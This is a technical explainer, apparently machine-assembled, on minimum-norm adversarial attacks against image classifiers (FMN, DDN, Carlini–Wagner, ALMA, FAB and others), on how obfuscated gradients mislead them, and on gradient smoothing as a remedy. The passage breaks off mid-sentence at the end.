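# Minimum-norm adversarial attacks on models with obfuscated gradients, and smoothing as a remedy

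## Minimum-norm attacks and obfuscated gradients: the basic ideas

A minimum-norm adversarial attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers use the size of that change to measure how robust the classifier is at that input, with a larger change meaning greater robustness. Most of these attacks use the gradient, which gives how fast the model's output changes as each input value changes, to choose how to change the input. On some models the gradient is zero, erratic or random, so the attack finds a larger change than necessary, or none at all, and the model looks more robust than it is. One proposed remedy is smoothing, in which the attacker averages the gradients at many slightly perturbed copies of the input and follows the average.

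### Scores, margins and norms

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and computes a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Write $f_j(x)$ for the score of class $j$ and $y$ for the true class. The margin loss is the true class's score minus the highest other score:

$$L(x, y) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

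If a picture of a cat scores 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck", its margin loss is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. If a slightly altered copy scores 3.1 for "cat" and 3.3 for "dog", its margin loss is −0.2, and the classifier labels it "dog". The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose margin loss is zero. An attacker tries to push the loss below zero while changing the image only slightly.

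The altered picture is an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines one as an input $x'$ that the model misclassifies and that lies within some small distance $\epsilon$ of a natural input $x$. This definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class.

Distance usually means a norm of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$. If a perturbation raises one pixel value by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the rest alone, its ℓ2 norm (the Euclidean length) is $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$, and its ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any single value) is 0.04. The two norms are close here because only two values changed, but they can differ much more when the change is spread over many values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. Shifting every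 value by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, whereas shifting a single value by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both.

Those sizes matter because the usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models at the first limit and 20 at the second on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. The spread-out perturbation just meets the ℓ∞ limit but is more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The single-value change meets the ℓ2 limit and is about sixteen times too large in ℓ∞. For larger images, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 size of 1.0 allows a change of all 255 brightness levels in one pixel, or 8 levels in each of a thousand pixels.

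A threat model specifies what the attacker may do and what the attacker knows. In the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ threat models, the attacker may add any perturbation whose norm stays within a set limit. In the white-box setting, assumed throughout this subject, the attacker has the model's full design and weights and can therefore compute gradients. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models highly limited as descriptions of real attackers, but argue that they are worth studying because a model that fails under such a restricted attack will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

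### Two ways to pose the search

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack, and they state the minimum-norm problem as

$$\delta^\star \in \arg\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(x+\delta, y) < 0, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

The first condition requires a misclassification, and the second keeps the result a valid image. If the classifier already gets $x$ wrong, the smallest perturbation is zero. Otherwise the problem is hard because $L$ is a non-convex function of the input. A search that moves only to better nearby points can stop at a perturbation that is better than all nearby ones but still longer than the shortest one.

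A fixed-budget attack turns the problem round. The attacker sets a size $\epsilon$ in advance and looks for the worst input within it:

$$\min_{\delta} L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

The attack succeeds if it gets the loss below zero. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and, if the step leaves the permitted region, moves the point back to the nearest permitted one. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) treat both kinds of attack as ways of solving one problem with two competing aims, a confident misclassification and a small perturbation. A fixed-budget attack maximises the confidence within a limit on the perturbation's size, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes any misclassification.

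One run of a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every perturbation size, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each size. Let $d(x)$ be the distance that the attack returns for image $x$, or infinity if the attack fails. Robust accuracy at size $\epsilon$ is the share of test images with $d(x) > \epsilon$. Suppose five images have ℓ2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, where 0 means that the model misclassifies the image without any perturbation. Robust accuracy is then 80% at size 0, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0, and the same five distances give the value at any size in between.

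The rest of the curve can change how defences compare. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of ℓ2 perturbation sizes, and 17 of them moved by five places or more.

### Every measured distance is an upper bound

Suppose the model is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer to the same input. If an attack returns a candidate at distance $d$, and a single pass through the model confirms that the answer is wrong, then the true minimum distance is at most $d$. It may be smaller, because the attack may have missed a closer error. Thus $d(x) \ge \|\delta^\star\|_p$ for every attack and every image, so the measured robust accuracy is never lower than the true one on the same test images.

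A linear classifier illustrates the gap because its true distance has a formula. With two inputs and the rule "class A if $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.5 > 0$", the point (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 1.0, and its ℓ2 distance to the boundary is $1.0/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 0.2$. An attack that could move only along the first axis would need a change of just over 0.33, so it would find a real adversarial example but overstate the distance by two-thirds. Deep networks have no such formula, so someone who has only the attack's result cannot tell how far it exceeds the true distance.

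A poor attack can only overstate robustness, so adding attacks or computation never raises the estimate. A high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or from a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues call the two "indistinguishable" under the usual fixed-budget evaluation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that none exists.

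Exact methods can compute the true distance, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that none had scaled beyond moderate-sized networks, with about 100,000 activations. Evaluators instead compare attacks with each other. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attack implementations and kept the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. This best known distance is much better than a single attack's result, but it is still an upper bound, and any weakness shared by all the attacks affects it too. Shared weaknesses are likely because, as Pintor and colleagues observe, most published attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together.

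The restriction to deterministic models matters because a model that draws fresh random numbers at each pass may misclassify an input on one pass and classify it correctly on the next. A single error at distance $d$ therefore establishes little. For some randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter test, which counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the input on all ten of ten passes.

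### Adversarial training

The most successful way to make a network robust in practice has been to train it on attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pose training as a nested problem,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell$ for the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model is wrong. The inner problem is a fixed-budget attack, which they solve approximately with PGD. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training scored 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under a 20-step PGD attack of size 8/255. The same architecture with adversarial training scored 87.3% and 45.8%. The gain has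 held up: four years later Pintor and colleagues gave 44.0% as the lowest robust accuracy then known for the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group.

### Obfuscated gradients

Many other defences of the period scored well because they spoiled the gradient that attackers used to find adversarial examples, although the examples themselves remained. This is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for the case in which the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable, and they distinguished three kinds.

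Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually alters no digit, so the encoding's gradient is zero almost everywhere. The encoding's designers tested it with an attack adapted to it, and a model using it kept 50% accuracy against perturbations of ℓ∞ size 0.031. Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth approximation of the encoding when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%.

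Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or its input. Each gradient is one draw from a distribution and may point in almost any direction. One example is stochastic activation pruning, which switches off a random selection of neurons at every pass. An attack that averaged ten gradient draws at each step and fixed a numerical instability reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0% at the same perturbation size.

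The third kind, vanishing or exploding gradients, arises when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. This computation behaves like an extremely deep network, so its gradient, a product of many slopes, shrinks towards zero or grows without limit. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to clean each image before classification. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46%, but this fell to 9% when attackers replaced the unusable gradient with an approximation.

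These examples come from a case study of nine defences from one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attackers could not lower their claimed robustness. Because the sample comes from a single conference early in the field's history, it is weak evidence of how common the problem is among current models. New cases still appear, however. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) proposes an architecture with a partly discrete step and reports that the design obfuscates gradients, so its evaluation also includes an attack that uses no gradients.

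Obfuscation leaves $\delta^\star$ unchanged and increases only the distance that a gradient-based attack reports. The upper bound $d(x)$ is then further from the true minimum distance, but this can't be seen from the reported number.

Athalye and colleagues judged that adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients, because ordinary gradient attacks on adversarially trained models sometimes succeed and the models pass the usual checks. However, flat regions can appear in a model without anyone designing them. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their adversarially trained model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had shrunk to three filters that output zero for any pixel below a threshold. Small changes to a dark enough pixel have no effect, so the model is really robust to them, but the gradient for that pixel is also exactly zero.

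### Two meanings of smoothing

The word "smoothing" names both a defence and an attacker's tool. Randomised smoothing, the defence, builds a new classifier out of an old one. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the old classifier on each and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the most probable class has probability $p_A$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

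$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the new classifier's answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. This is a lower bound on the distance to an error, the counterpart of the upper bound that an attack supplies. It holds for the smoothed classifier only and gives no information about the original.

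Attackers use loss smoothing to choose the direction of each step, without changing the model. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) add Gaussian noise to several copies of the current image at each step, compute the gradient at each copy and step along the mean gradient. The attack succeeds only if the original model misclassifies the candidate image with no noise added.

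A third technique, Expectation over Transformation (EoT), also averages gradients, usually over the randomness of the defence itself, as in the attack on stochastic activation pruning. Eustratiadis and colleagues stress that this gives a better estimate of the gradient at one point but no information about the gradient nearby. On a deterministic model, every draw would be the same, so averaging would change nothing. Loss smoothing samples the neighbourhood, so it can change the direction of the step on deterministic models too. Some authors also use the name EoT for averaging over random changes that the attacker makes to the input, and in that sense the two techniques overlap.

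### The conjecture about FMN

The proposal to combine loss smoothing with a minimum-norm attack comes from the limitations paragraph of the FMN paper. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN, which alternately adjusts a size limit and the perturbation inside it, with earlier minimum-norm attacks in four norms. They write that FMN consistently found smaller perturbations in ℓ0 (which counts the altered values) and ℓ1 (which adds up the sizes of the changes), but "only rivals" the other attacks in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, especially on robust models "which may present obfuscated gradients". As a remedy, they suggest smoothing strategies, such as averaging gradients on randomly perturbed inputs, to help find better descent directions. They call this an interesting extension but did not try it in the paper.

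Both parts of that passage are tentative. "May present" is a guess about the models, and the paper is equally cautious elsewhere, suggesting "noisy gradients and flat regions" around the clean images as a possible reason why FMN did slightly worse in a few cases. "Only rivals" describes a tie, which could have other causes. Two attacks that both come close to the true minimum will perform about equally well whatever the gradients are like. FMN also faced four other attacks in ℓ2 but only one in ℓ0. The number of competitors can't fully explain the results, though, because FMN faced the same two attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and pulled ahead only in ℓ1. Most of the robust models in the comparison were adversarially trained, which weakens the conjecture because Athalye and colleagues had found that adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients. The flat first layer of the MNIST model supports the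 conjecture.

Later work raises the same concern. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues, a team that includes three of FMN's four authors, made FMN part of a larger pool of minimum-norm attacks. One limitation they list is that the pool contains only gradient-based attacks and so does not faithfully evaluate defences that rely on gradient obfuscation.

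## How minimum-norm attacks use the gradient

FMN uses the model's gradient to choose a direction in which to change the image and to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. It also needs a correct test of whether the model misclassifies the current image. This test uses only the model's scores, so on a deterministic model it is correct regardless of the gradient. Other minimum-norm attacks combine these elements differently, and some don't estimate the distance.

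### The distance estimate

Let $L$ be the margin loss at the current image and $g$ its gradient there. If the image changes by a small amount $r$, the loss becomes approximately $L + g \cdot r$, where $g \cdot r$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose that this approximation held all the way to the boundary. The attacker would then need a change with $g \cdot r = -L$. Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can achieve:

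$$|g \cdot r| \le \|g\|_q \, \|r\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has size $L / \|g\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values.

As an example, take a classifier with two inputs and the margin loss $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1.3$, whose gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. At the point (0.9, 0.9), the margin is 5. The gradient's ℓ2 norm is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 5/5 = 1. The gradient's ℓ1 norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

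Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give formulas for the change that attains each distance:

$$r_{\ell_2} = -\frac{L}{\|g\|_2^2}\, g, \qquad r_{\ell_\infty} = -\frac{L}{\|g\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

In the example, the ℓ2 solution is (−0.6, −0.8), which changes each input in proportion to its gradient and lowers the margin by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The ℓ∞ solution is (−0.71, −0.71), which lowers the margin by the same total. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each input separately, so the best perturbation changes every input by the maximum allowed amount, and the gradient determines only the sign of each change.

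The estimate doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times larger, the margin would be 50 and the gradient (30, 40), and both distances would stay the same. The estimate is exact here because the classifier is linear, but for a deep network it is a guess based on the gradient at one point.

### FMN step by step

FMN starts with no perturbation ($\delta = 0$), a size limit $\epsilon$ of zero and no recorded solution. Pintor and colleagues then repeat the following procedure:

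1. Compute the margin loss $L$ and its gradient $g$ at the current image $x + \delta$.
2. If the model has classified every image so far correctly, set $\epsilon = \|\delta\|_p + L/\|g\|_q$.
3. If the model classifies the current image correctly but misclassified an earlier one, raise the limit to $\epsilon(1+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a small fraction.
4. If the model misclassifies the current image, record $\delta$ if it is the shortest solution so far, $\delta^\star$. Then lower the limit to $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ or to $\|\delta^\star\|_p$, whichever is smaller.
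5. Move the perturbation against the gradient: $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
6. If $\delta$ is now larger than $\epsilon$, project it back to the nearest perturbation of permitted size.
7. Clip the pixel values of $x + \delta$ to the range from 0 to 1.

The second instruction adds the size of the existing perturbation to the estimated remaining distance. By the triangle inequality, this limit is always large enough to include the nearest point on the boundary predicted by the linear approximation. Once FMN has found a misclassified image, it stops using the distance estimate and changes the limit by a set fraction at each step, raising or lowering it based only on the yes-or-no test. Unlike a poor direction, which can do harm at every step, a poor distance estimate can therefore do direct harm only before the first success.

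In ℓ2, the projection in the sixth instruction multiplies the whole perturbation by one factor, which shortens it without changing its direction. In ℓ∞, the projection clips each entry to the range $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$.

The linear example shows how these rules work together in ℓ∞. For simplicity, the table uses a constant step size of 1 and a constant fraction $\gamma$ of 0.05.

| Step | Rule for the limit | Limit $\epsilon$ | Perturbation after projection | New margin |
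|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distance estimate | 0.714 | (−0.600, −0.714) | 0.343 |
| 2 | distance estimate | 0.763 | (−0.763, −0.763) | −0.343 |
| 3 | shrink by 5% | 0.725 | (−0.725, −0.725) | −0.076 |
| 4 | shrink by 5% | 0.689 | (−0.689, −0.689) | 0.178 |
| 5 | grow by 5% | 0.723 | (−0.723, −0.723) | −0.063 |

The first success comes at step 2, with a perturbation of 0.763. By step 5 the best solution is 0.723, about 1% above the true distance of 0.714. With a constant $\gamma$ the limit would keep jumping back and forth across the boundary by about 5%, so FMN reduces $\gamma$ along a cosine curve:

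$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\left(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the current step and $K$ the total number of steps. Pintor and colleagues ran 1,000 steps in their experiments, starting $\gamma$ at 0.05 or 0.3 and ending at 0.0001. A $\gamma$ that starts at 0.3 falls to about 0.15 halfway through and 0.007 after 900 steps. The step size $\alpha$ follows a curve of the same shape down to 0.00001. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so a full run uses 2,000 queries. Pintor and colleagues count only the forward passes and report 1,000.

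In more than one dimension, the jumps across the boundary also move the perturbation sideways. If the perturbation has reached the boundary but does not point directly against the gradient, the next step turns it slightly towards that direction, and the projection shortens it again. In ℓ2, the point therefore moves along the boundary towards the original image. It stops where the perturbation and the gradient point in opposite directions, as (−0.6, −0.8) and (3, 4) do in the example. No small sideways move from there improves the solution to first order.

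Because the search keeps crossing the boundary, the model may classify the last image correctly, or an earlier image may have fooled the model with a smaller perturbation. FMN therefore returns the smallest successful perturbation it recorded. Cinà and colleagues note that many attack implementations return only the last image. Their benchmark tracks every image that an attack submits to the model and keeps the best.

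FMN can also start from an image that the model already assigns to another class. A ten-step binary search along the line between that image and the original finds a point near the boundary, and FMN then proceeds as usual from that point. Pintor and colleagues ran each setting of the attack from both kinds of starting point.

### Why the step size differs between norms

The fifth instruction divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm even when FMN is minimising another norm. A step size of 1 moves the image by exactly 1 in ℓ2, but by much less in ℓ∞. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the step would change each value by only $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$. Real gradients are uneven, and a value whose gradient is a hundredth of the typical size would change by about 0.0002.

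Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 in ℓ∞, against 1, 5 and 10 in ℓ2, explaining that the normalised step "yields much smaller updates" in the ℓ∞ norm. A large step also brings the result closer to the ideal ℓ∞ perturbation. With a step size of 1,000, the value that had changed by 0.0002 would change by about 0.2, far beyond the usual limit of 8/255, so the projection would cut it back to that limit. Nearly every value then changes by plus or minus $\epsilon$, as in the formula that uses only signs, so the result depends on the sign of nearly every gradient entry but hardly at all on the entries' relative sizes. In the two-input example, a first step of size 1 gave (−0.600, −0.714), but a step of size 10 gives (−6, −8), which the projection turns into (−0.714, −0.714), the exact minimiser.

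### DDN: direction from the gradient, size from the test

FMN extends an ℓ2 attack called Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. DDN makes no distance estimate. It starts with a size of $\epsilon = 1$, multiplies this by $1-\gamma$ after a misclassification and by $1+\gamma$ otherwise, and then sets the perturbation to

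$$\delta_k = \epsilon_k \, \frac{\delta_{k-1} + \alpha u}{\|\delta_{k-1} + \alpha u\|_2},$$

where $u$ is the gradient of the training loss, scaled to length 1. The gradient affects only the direction of the perturbation. Its size depends entirely on the record of successes and failures. If the boundary is at a distance of 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.05, DDN needs about 45 successful steps to shrink from 1 to 0.1, whereas an accurate distance estimate would give the right size at once.

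In DDN, Rony and colleagues scale the gradient to length 1 because its raw length changes too much during the search for any fixed multiple of it to be a suitable step throughout. DDN follows the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. On a trained model this probability is often very close to 1 for the original image. The loss then starts near zero and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, and the gradient's length changes with it. FMN uses the margin loss, which is less prone to this problem, but it still normalises the step.

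DDN always stretches or shrinks the perturbation to size $\epsilon$, while FMN only shortens perturbations that exceed $\epsilon$. Pintor and colleagues made this change because constant rescaling hinders the search in other norms, especially those that favour changes to few pixels. DDN's fixed $\gamma$ is useful because one increase and one decrease together multiply the size by $(1+\gamma)(1-\gamma) = 1-\gamma^2$. The size therefore shrinks slowly as the search crosses back and forth over the decision boundary, by 0.25% every two steps if $\gamma$ is 0.05.

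DDN's main attraction was speed. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it took less than ten minutes, while the leading ℓ2 attack of the time took more than 35 hours and found larger perturbations.

### Carlini–Wagner: a penalty with a searched constant

That slower rival was the Carlini–Wagner attack, published in 2017. It has no explicit size limit. In ℓ2 it uses gradient descent to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the margin loss:

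$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(L(x+\delta, y),\, 0\big).$$

The second term is a penalty that is zero once the image reaches the boundary. The constant $c$ weights this penalty against the first term, and its right value depends on how steep the model is. In the linear example, the sum is smallest at $\delta = -\tfrac{c}{2}(3, 4)$ as long as the margin there is positive. With $c = 0.2$ this gives (−0.3, −0.4), which leaves a margin of 2.5, so the attack fails. With $c = 0.4$ it gives (−0.6, −0.8), exactly on the boundary. If all scores were ten times smaller, the boundary would be in the same place but the attack would need $c = 4$. In general, the smallest sufficient constant for a linear model is $2L/\|g\|_2^2$.

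A constant that is too large also causes trouble. In the linear example the minimum stays on the boundary, but on a real network the penalty dominates the early steps and, according to Rony and colleagues, the attack ends with more noise than it needs. The best constants they found for MNIST images ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of more than 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed larger constants, as one would expect if their scores change more slowly with the input.

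The attack therefore runs a complete minimisation for one value of $c$, raises or lowers $c$ depending on whether it succeeded, and starts again. A common setting is nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps each. The yes-or-no test determines the next $c$ once per round, whereas in DDN it determines the next perturbation size at every step.

### ALMA and PDPGD: adjusting the penalty during the search

In optimisation theory, the ideal weight on a constraint is called a Lagrange multiplier. Two later attacks update an estimate of this weight at every step, so they need only one run.

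The first is the Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA). Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, minimise

$$D(x+\delta, x) + P(m, \rho, \mu),$$

where $D$ is the chosen distance, $m$ is a version of the margin, $\mu$ is the current weight and $\rho$ controls how sharply the penalty $P$ rises when the model is still right. After each step they move the weight towards the slope of the penalty:

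$$\mu \leftarrow a\mu + (1-a)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial m}(m, \rho, \mu).$$

This slope is larger than $\mu$ while the model classifies the image correctly and smaller once the model misclassifies it. With the penalty function and $\mu = \rho = 1$, a positive margin of 0.4 gives a slope of 1.88, while a negative margin of −0.2 gives 0.69. Averaging with the number $a$ makes the weight change gradually. Without averaging, the weight jumped to high values and made the search unstable. In an illustration with one MNIST image, the final ℓ2 distance was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with $a = 0.9$.

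ALMA divides the ordinary margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which protects it from one cause of useless gradients. For the earlier picture, with scores of 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck", the ratio is 1.5/3.7 ≈ 0.41, and it stays the same if a designer multiplies all the scores by a thousand. Rony and colleagues chose this ratio because extreme scaling of the scores may cause gradient masking. They tested ALMA with ℓ1, ℓ2 and two measures of visible difference, but did not offer an ℓ∞ version.

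Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD) covers the ℓ∞ norm. Matyasko and Chau (2021) describe its search as a game between two players. The first changes the perturbation to reduce a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss. The second changes the weights, giving the loss more weight while the model classifies the image correctly and less after a misclassification. The first player needs a gradient, so it uses a smooth loss, $\log(1+e^{L})$, in place of a yes-or-no test for misclassification. The second player uses the test itself. An error in the gradient can therefore send the perturbation in the wrong direction, but it can't make the attack count a correctly classified image as a success.

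PDPGD reduces the loss and the size in separate operations. It first takes a gradient step on the loss alone, which gives an intermediate perturbation $v$. It then replaces $v$ with the perturbation $u$ that minimises

$$\lambda\|u\|_p + \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - v\|_2^2,$$

a compromise between being small and staying close to $v$. This is called a proximal step, and it has a simple solution in each norm. In ℓ2 it shortens the whole perturbation by $\lambda$. With $v = (-0.6, -0.8)$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the result is (−0.36, −0.48). In ℓ∞ it trims the largest entries to a common level, with $\lambda$ as the total amount removed, so the same $v$ becomes (−0.5, −0.5).

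The proximal step solves a problem specific to ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of the perturbation, so its gradient is zero for all the others. Ordinary gradient descent makes little progress because it reduces the largest entry until another becomes the largest, then reduces that one while the first grows back. The ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this by penalising every entry above a threshold and lowering the threshold in rounds. PDPGD's proximal step reduces all the large entries in one operation. Matyasko and Chau also define a simpler version, PDGD, which includes the norm in the ordinary gradient step and works well when the norm is smooth, as the ℓ2 norm is everywhere except at zero.

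### DeepFool and FAB: repeated linearisation

DeepFool relies most directly on the distance estimate. At each step it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, uses the formula to find the shortest change, applies that change, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that with two classes this is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. The search often ends on the boundary, so they lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

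With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class $j$ separately and moves towards the nearest:

$$\min_{j \ne y} \frac{|f_j(x) - f_y(x)|}{\|\nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f_y(x)\|_q}.$$

The class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest. Suppose one wrong class scores 5 below the true class and the gradient of that gap has length 5, while another scores 6 below and its gradient has length 12. Dividing each gap by the length of its gradient gives estimated ℓ2 distances of 1 and 0.5, so the second class is closer despite its lower score. FMN would start towards the first class, because it follows the margin loss, which depends only on the highest-scoring wrong class. One remedy is to run the attack towards several classes in turn, as Scionis and colleagues do in their 2026 evaluation with the nine most likely wrong classes.

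DeepFool is fast, but it stops at the first boundary point it crosses and never tries to get closer to the original image. Its designers describe it as greedy and give no guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) corrects this weakness. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, project both the current image $x_i$ and the original $x_0$ onto the approximate boundary and take a weighted average:

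$$x_{i+1} = (1-a)\,\mathrm{proj}(x_i) + a\,\mathrm{proj}(x_0), \qquad a = \min\left\{\frac{d_i}{d_i + d_0},\; a_{\max}\right\}.$$

Here $d_i$ and $d_0$ are the distances of the current and original images from the approximate boundary. The projection of the original image pulls the search back towards the original. The weight on this pull falls as the current image nears the boundary, and is capped, for example at 0.1, because the linear approximation is less reliable far from the point where the attack computed it. FAB moves slightly further than this formula implies, to help it cross the boundary. When it crosses, it goes back a tenth of the way towards the original and continues from there. A final search along the line to the original uses three forward passes to shorten the best perturbation.

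FAB's projection also respects the limits on pixel values. Suppose the margin loss in the two-input example is $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 0.4$ instead, and the search starts at (1.0, 0.6), again with a margin of 5. The shortest ℓ2 change leads to (0.4, −0.2), which is not a valid image. Croce and Hein describe DeepFool as projecting first and then clipping, which gives (0.4, 0) and leaves a margin of 0.8. FAB directly finds the nearest valid point on the boundary, at about (0.13, 0), by moving the first input further to make up for the limit on the second.

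FAB has no step size, since the distance estimate determines how far each move goes. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant or adding the same constant to each doesn't affect it either. Croce and Hein present these properties as protection against gradient masking. The properties do protect against masking caused by the scale of the scores, which can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish, but they don't make the slope at one point a better guide to a distant boundary. FAB relies on that slope throughout the search, whereas FMN uses it to set the perturbation size only until it first finds an adversarial example.

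FAB requires a lot of computation because it computes gradients for all rival classes. In the ALMA experiments, Rony and colleagues counted 201 forward and 1,000 backward passes for 100 steps of FAB on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 of each for FMN and DDN.

### Shared assumptions

All these attacks assume that the gradient at the current image helps them find the boundary, but some assume more than others. DeepFool and FAB need the linear approximation to predict where the boundary is, and FMN needs this until it first succeeds. DDN, ALMA and PDPGD only need moving downhill on the loss to lead eventually to a misclassification. Croce and Hein note that many common networks are piecewise linear, so the approximation is exact close to the current image. It can fail as soon as the search enters a neighbouring piece, and the gradient doesn't indicate how far away that piece is.

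A second assumption is that a local search will reach a nearby part of the boundary, which does not always happen. For one CIFAR-10 image of a ship shown by Pintor and colleagues, most attacks changed the predicted class to "airplane", but FMN found a much smaller perturbation that changed it to "dog".

Attackers start the search several times so that they depend less on a single route. FAB's random restarts begin at half the distance of the best solution so far, and the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies. Scionis and colleagues run most of their attacks, including APGDmin, from five random starting points. APGDmin is a newer attack that borrows FMN's distance estimate and its rules for the size limit. Restarts give the search more chances to reach a nearer part of the boundary, but every run still depends on the gradient at each image it visits.

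## How each kind of gradient obfuscation misleads the search

### Small gradients and rescaled scores

Obfuscation can spoil a minimum-norm attack's direction, its distance estimate or its success test, depending on how the gradient fails. A gradient that is merely small does no harm to an attack like FMN. As the two-input example showed, FMN's distance estimate doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and neither do its direction or its success test. If a designer multiplies every score by a positive constant $a$, the constant cancels:

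$$\frac{aL}{\|ag\|_q} = \frac{L}{\|g\|_q}, \qquad \frac{ag}{\|ag\|_2} = \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \mathrm{sign}(aL) = \mathrm{sign}(L).$$

FMN uses the margin and its gradient only through these three quantities, so in exact arithmetic a run on the rescaled model visits the same images and returns the same distance, even if $a$ is one millionth. Problems arise when the gradient is small compared with the margin, or when the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

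Attacks that follow the cross-entropy loss meet the rounding problem much sooner. With two classes, the gradient of that loss is

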